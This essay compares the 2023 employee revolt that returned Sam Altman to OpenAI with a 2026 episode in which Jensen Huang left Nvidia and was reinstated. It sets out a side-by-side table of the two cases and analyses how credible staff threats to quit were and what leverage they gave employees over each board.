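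The most direct comparison of the two staff campaigns was Wright's (2026) *Nvidia Employees Are Pushing for a Sam Altman 2.0*, published on 13 November. Wright recounted the OpenAI revolt and noted that Altman's board had objected, at least ostensibly, to how he led the company, whereas the allegations against Huang involved his personal life. Wright added that an alleged affair with a subordinate was still company business. Wright thought Nvidia's directors might change their minds, especially if the backlash grew to the level of 2023, but considered it unlikely at that point. The directors did change their minds, although Nvidia employees never made a threat comparable to that of OpenAI's staff.

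The distinction between leadership and private life looks weaker now than it did on 13 November. *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Tian et al., 2026) reports that Harvey Jones, Nvidia's chair, told employees on 18 November that the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor". That is a fuller reason than Nvidia gave publicly, and the charge about candor is close to what OpenAI's board said about Altman. A board depends on its chief executive for most of what it knows about the company, so if he misleads the directors about one thing, they have reason to wonder about the rest.

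Most of 中国企业家杂志's long article of 14 November is about OpenAI. The magazine used Huang's departure to ask why a board with the legal power to fire a chief executive had to take him back, and how well companies prepare to lose a leader they depend on.

At a conference held by the news site Semafor on 16 November, the moderator raised the comparison with Altman. *OpenAI CEO首发声* (财经会议圈, 2026) reports this exchange and adds that the framing of the Stand with Jensen letter was highly similar to that of the OpenAI staff letter. The letters were similar in their main request, which was to reinstate a founder, but OpenAI's employees also demanded that the directors resign, and threatened to leave if their demands were not met.

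Altman expressed sympathy for Huang but wouldn't support his return. *Sam Altman (Who Knows a Thing or Two About Getting Fired)* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't think I know enough to answer that question." *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026) takes its title from Altman's description of Huang. Altman also had a business reason for tact, because Nvidia had guaranteed up to $105 billion of commitments for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, and OpenAI would need to work with whoever ran Nvidia.

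凤凰网科技's *罢免AI巨头CEO不容易* (2026) reports that, after Huang's reinstatement, *The Wall Street Journal* noted that neither board's decision had lasted two weeks. The newspaper blamed Silicon Valley's founder worship, which venture investors had encouraged for 15 years. Investors often give founders extra votes, but neither Altman nor Huang had them. Both men owed their return to people who thought the company needed them rather than to legal control.

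Tian and the two colleagues were more interested in how unusual Huang's return was. They listed chief executives who had lost their jobs over relationships or dishonesty, including Mark Hurd at HP in 2010 and Harry Stonecipher at Boeing in 2005, and wrote that such departures follow an "altogether different script" from founders' comebacks. A few well-known examples can't establish a rule. Hurd and Stonecipher also hadn't founded their companies, so it is hard to tell whether they didn't return because of their misconduct or because they lacked a founder's following.

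### The two cases side by side

The Nvidia figures in this table for staff signers assume that everyone who claimed to work there did.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the chief executive left | The board dismissed him | He resigned, by most accounts under pressure |
| Alleged misconduct | Lack of candor with the board, resistance to oversight | Relationships, including one with a direct subordinate; lack of candor; a suspected foreign intelligence operation around him |
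| Share of staff who signed | 745 of about 770, or 97% | About 7,500 to 10,000 of 42,000, or 18% to 24% |
| How signers were identified | As employees of a company small enough to check the names | By their own unverified statements |
| Threat or appeal | Threat to quit | Appeal |
| Another employer waiting | Microsoft, with matching salaries | None for the staff as a group |
| Employees' financial stake | Unlisted shares, with a sale pending | Listed shares, which staff could generally sell once they owned them |
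| Type of board | Nonprofit board that investors could not vote out | Board elected by shareholders |
| Time out of office | Four to five days | 11 days |
| Directors who left | Three of the four who had dismissed him | None announced with the reinstatement |
| Investigation | Began after his return and ended in March 2024 | Began before he resigned and was unfinished when he returned |

### How a threat to leave gives employees power

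A board that gives in to its staff loses authority and may have to work with a chief executive it distrusts, but if it refuses, it risks losing the people who threatened to go. Roughly, the directors should give in when p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that employees carry out the threat, L is the damage if they do, and C is the damage from backing down.

OpenAI's employees could make L very large. If all 745 who signed had left, the directors would have been in charge of about 25 people. OpenAI's most valuable asset was its researchers' knowledge, and it could not have replaced that many employees in a few weeks.

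A threat to quit is usually hard to make credible. Employees who leave lose their pay and their colleagues, so an employer can often assume that angry employees will stay. Microsoft changed that by offering OpenAI's employees the same pay and the chance to keep working with their colleagues and Altman. It had also obtained access to OpenAI's technology when it invested in 2019, according to 中国企业家杂志, so researchers would not have had to start from nothing. The employees who resigned over the first weekend made the threat more credible because they had already given up their jobs.

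A threat like this also becomes more believable as more people join it. Someone who leaves alone gives up colleagues, interesting work and potentially valuable shares. If nearly everyone else is leaving, most of those things will disappear anyway, so there is little reason to stay. The first signers took a risk, but by the time 700 people had signed, it may have been riskier to refuse.

Still, many of them may have been bluffing. A mass departure would have ruined the share sale they were hoping for, and Campbell signed partly to avoid a move to Microsoft. But the directors could not tell who was bluffing, and losing even half the signers, about 370 people, might have been fatal. Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence that the danger seemed real to the directors. He had written the case against Altman but signed the letter calling for his return because he thought the company might not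 survive otherwise.

### Whether Nvidia's employees had a credible threat

Nvidia's employees did not organise a threat to leave. Nader Khalil's warning to the board, which Borja reported, came closest, but it included no promise by anyone to leave. Darrell Dai resigned, but only on his own behalf. Directors can learn about morale from an appeal, but they lose nothing immediately if they reject it.

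Nvidia's staff also had no equivalent of Microsoft to go to. Musk said it "would be an honor" to hire Huang, though Wright reported this with some scepticism about whether he meant it, and Musk did not extend the offer to Nvidia's staff. Nvidia's engineers could no doubt have found good jobs, but they would have scattered among many employers, without Huang and without most of their colleagues. Huang was trying to return to Nvidia, so leaving would have taken them further from him. If he had started a new company and begun hiring, they could have left to join him.

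Nvidia's size made a general walkout nearly impossible. To match OpenAI's 97%, about 40,600 people in many countries, under different employment laws, would have had to threaten to quit, and no rival could have hired them all within a week. If all of the roughly 10,000 self-described employees mentioned by the Hindustan Times had been genuine and had left together, it would have been a disaster for Nvidia's plans, but the company would still have had about 32,000 people.

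Still, a threat to leave can be effective without 97% of the staff behind it. OpenAI's entire 2023 staff of 770 would be less than 2% of Nvidia's. If 770 of Nvidia's leading chip architects and software engineers left, the company might suffer more than if it lost several thousand other employees. Khalil's word "irreplaceable" suggests this version of the argument, which is the most plausible way for Nvidia's employees to have had real power.

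But such a group would have needed to come forward, or at least to tell the directors privately that its members would leave. No report identifies such a group. The harm would also have appeared more slowly than at OpenAI, where it would have begun the next morning. Advanced chips take years to develop, and Nvidia could have kept selling finished designs for some time.

Employees' shares gave them a strong interest in the outcome, but owning shares did not make a threat to quit more believable. Nvidia's share price closed at $156.14 on 16 November, about 35% below its high of 6 October, according to 财经会议圈. Shares worth $500,000 at that high would have fallen to about $325,000. When Huang returned on 23 November, the price rose by about 31% in a day, according to Garfinkle. Shares worth $300,000 at the previous close would have gained about $93,000. Technology shares had fallen sharply the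 week before, so part of the rise may have been a general recovery.

These sums also explain why a walkout would have been an odd way to get Huang back. If thousands of engineers had announced that they were leaving, the share price would probably have fallen further, and the engineers would have lost money on their own shares. OpenAI's employees also risked reducing the value of their shares by leaving, but those shares were already in danger of becoming nearly worthless, and they could not sell them on an exchange. Nvidia's employees owned part of a very profitable company that was still working normally.

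Another reason share awards tend to keep employees at a company is that technology companies usually release them over several years, and anyone who quits gives up the unreleased shares. The fall in the share price made those awards worth less, which weakened the incentive to stay just when staff were most upset. Colette Kress's offer of new shares in December would have strengthened it again.

Nvidia employees who held shares could in principle have voted against the directors at the next annual meeting, whereas OpenAI's staff had no vote over their nonprofit board. But that vote could not have helped within 11 days, and the votes of large investment funds would have mattered far more. Nvidia's directors did, however, have to care about the share price in a way that OpenAI's directors did not. The employees therefore had little power themselves but were on the same side as investors, who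 had much more.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison is most useful for explaining how both boards lost control of the argument. Each removed a founder suddenly and said very little about why, which gave his supporters several days to make their case. The OpenAI directors had 52 pages of reasons but published only one sentence of them. A fuller account probably would not have changed employees' minds, given what Murati and Sutskever did, but it would have made the dismissal easier to defend.

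In both cases the chief executive also returned before investigators had finished investigating him. They then had to examine a man whose return the company had already celebrated, and a finding against him would have embarrassed the people who had brought him back.

The comparison is misleading if it suggests that a staff revolt restored Huang as it had restored Altman. Even OpenAI's employees did not bring Altman back alone. The *Journal* emphasised pressure from investors, while Tian and the two colleagues credited an employee uprising, and the two explanations are hard to separate. The employees' threat would have been much weaker without Microsoft's offer, but if the employees had not revolted, Microsoft would have hired only Altman and a few of his friends, and the board might have survived.

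The two men also returned on different terms. Altman came back without a seat on the board and did not regain it until March 2024, while Huang got his seat back on the first day. OpenAI's staff had the stronger threat, so if staff pressure had been the main force in both cases, Altman would probably have won the better terms. However, OpenAI's staff did get a new board, while Nvidia's employees went back to work under the directors who had accepted Huang's resignation.
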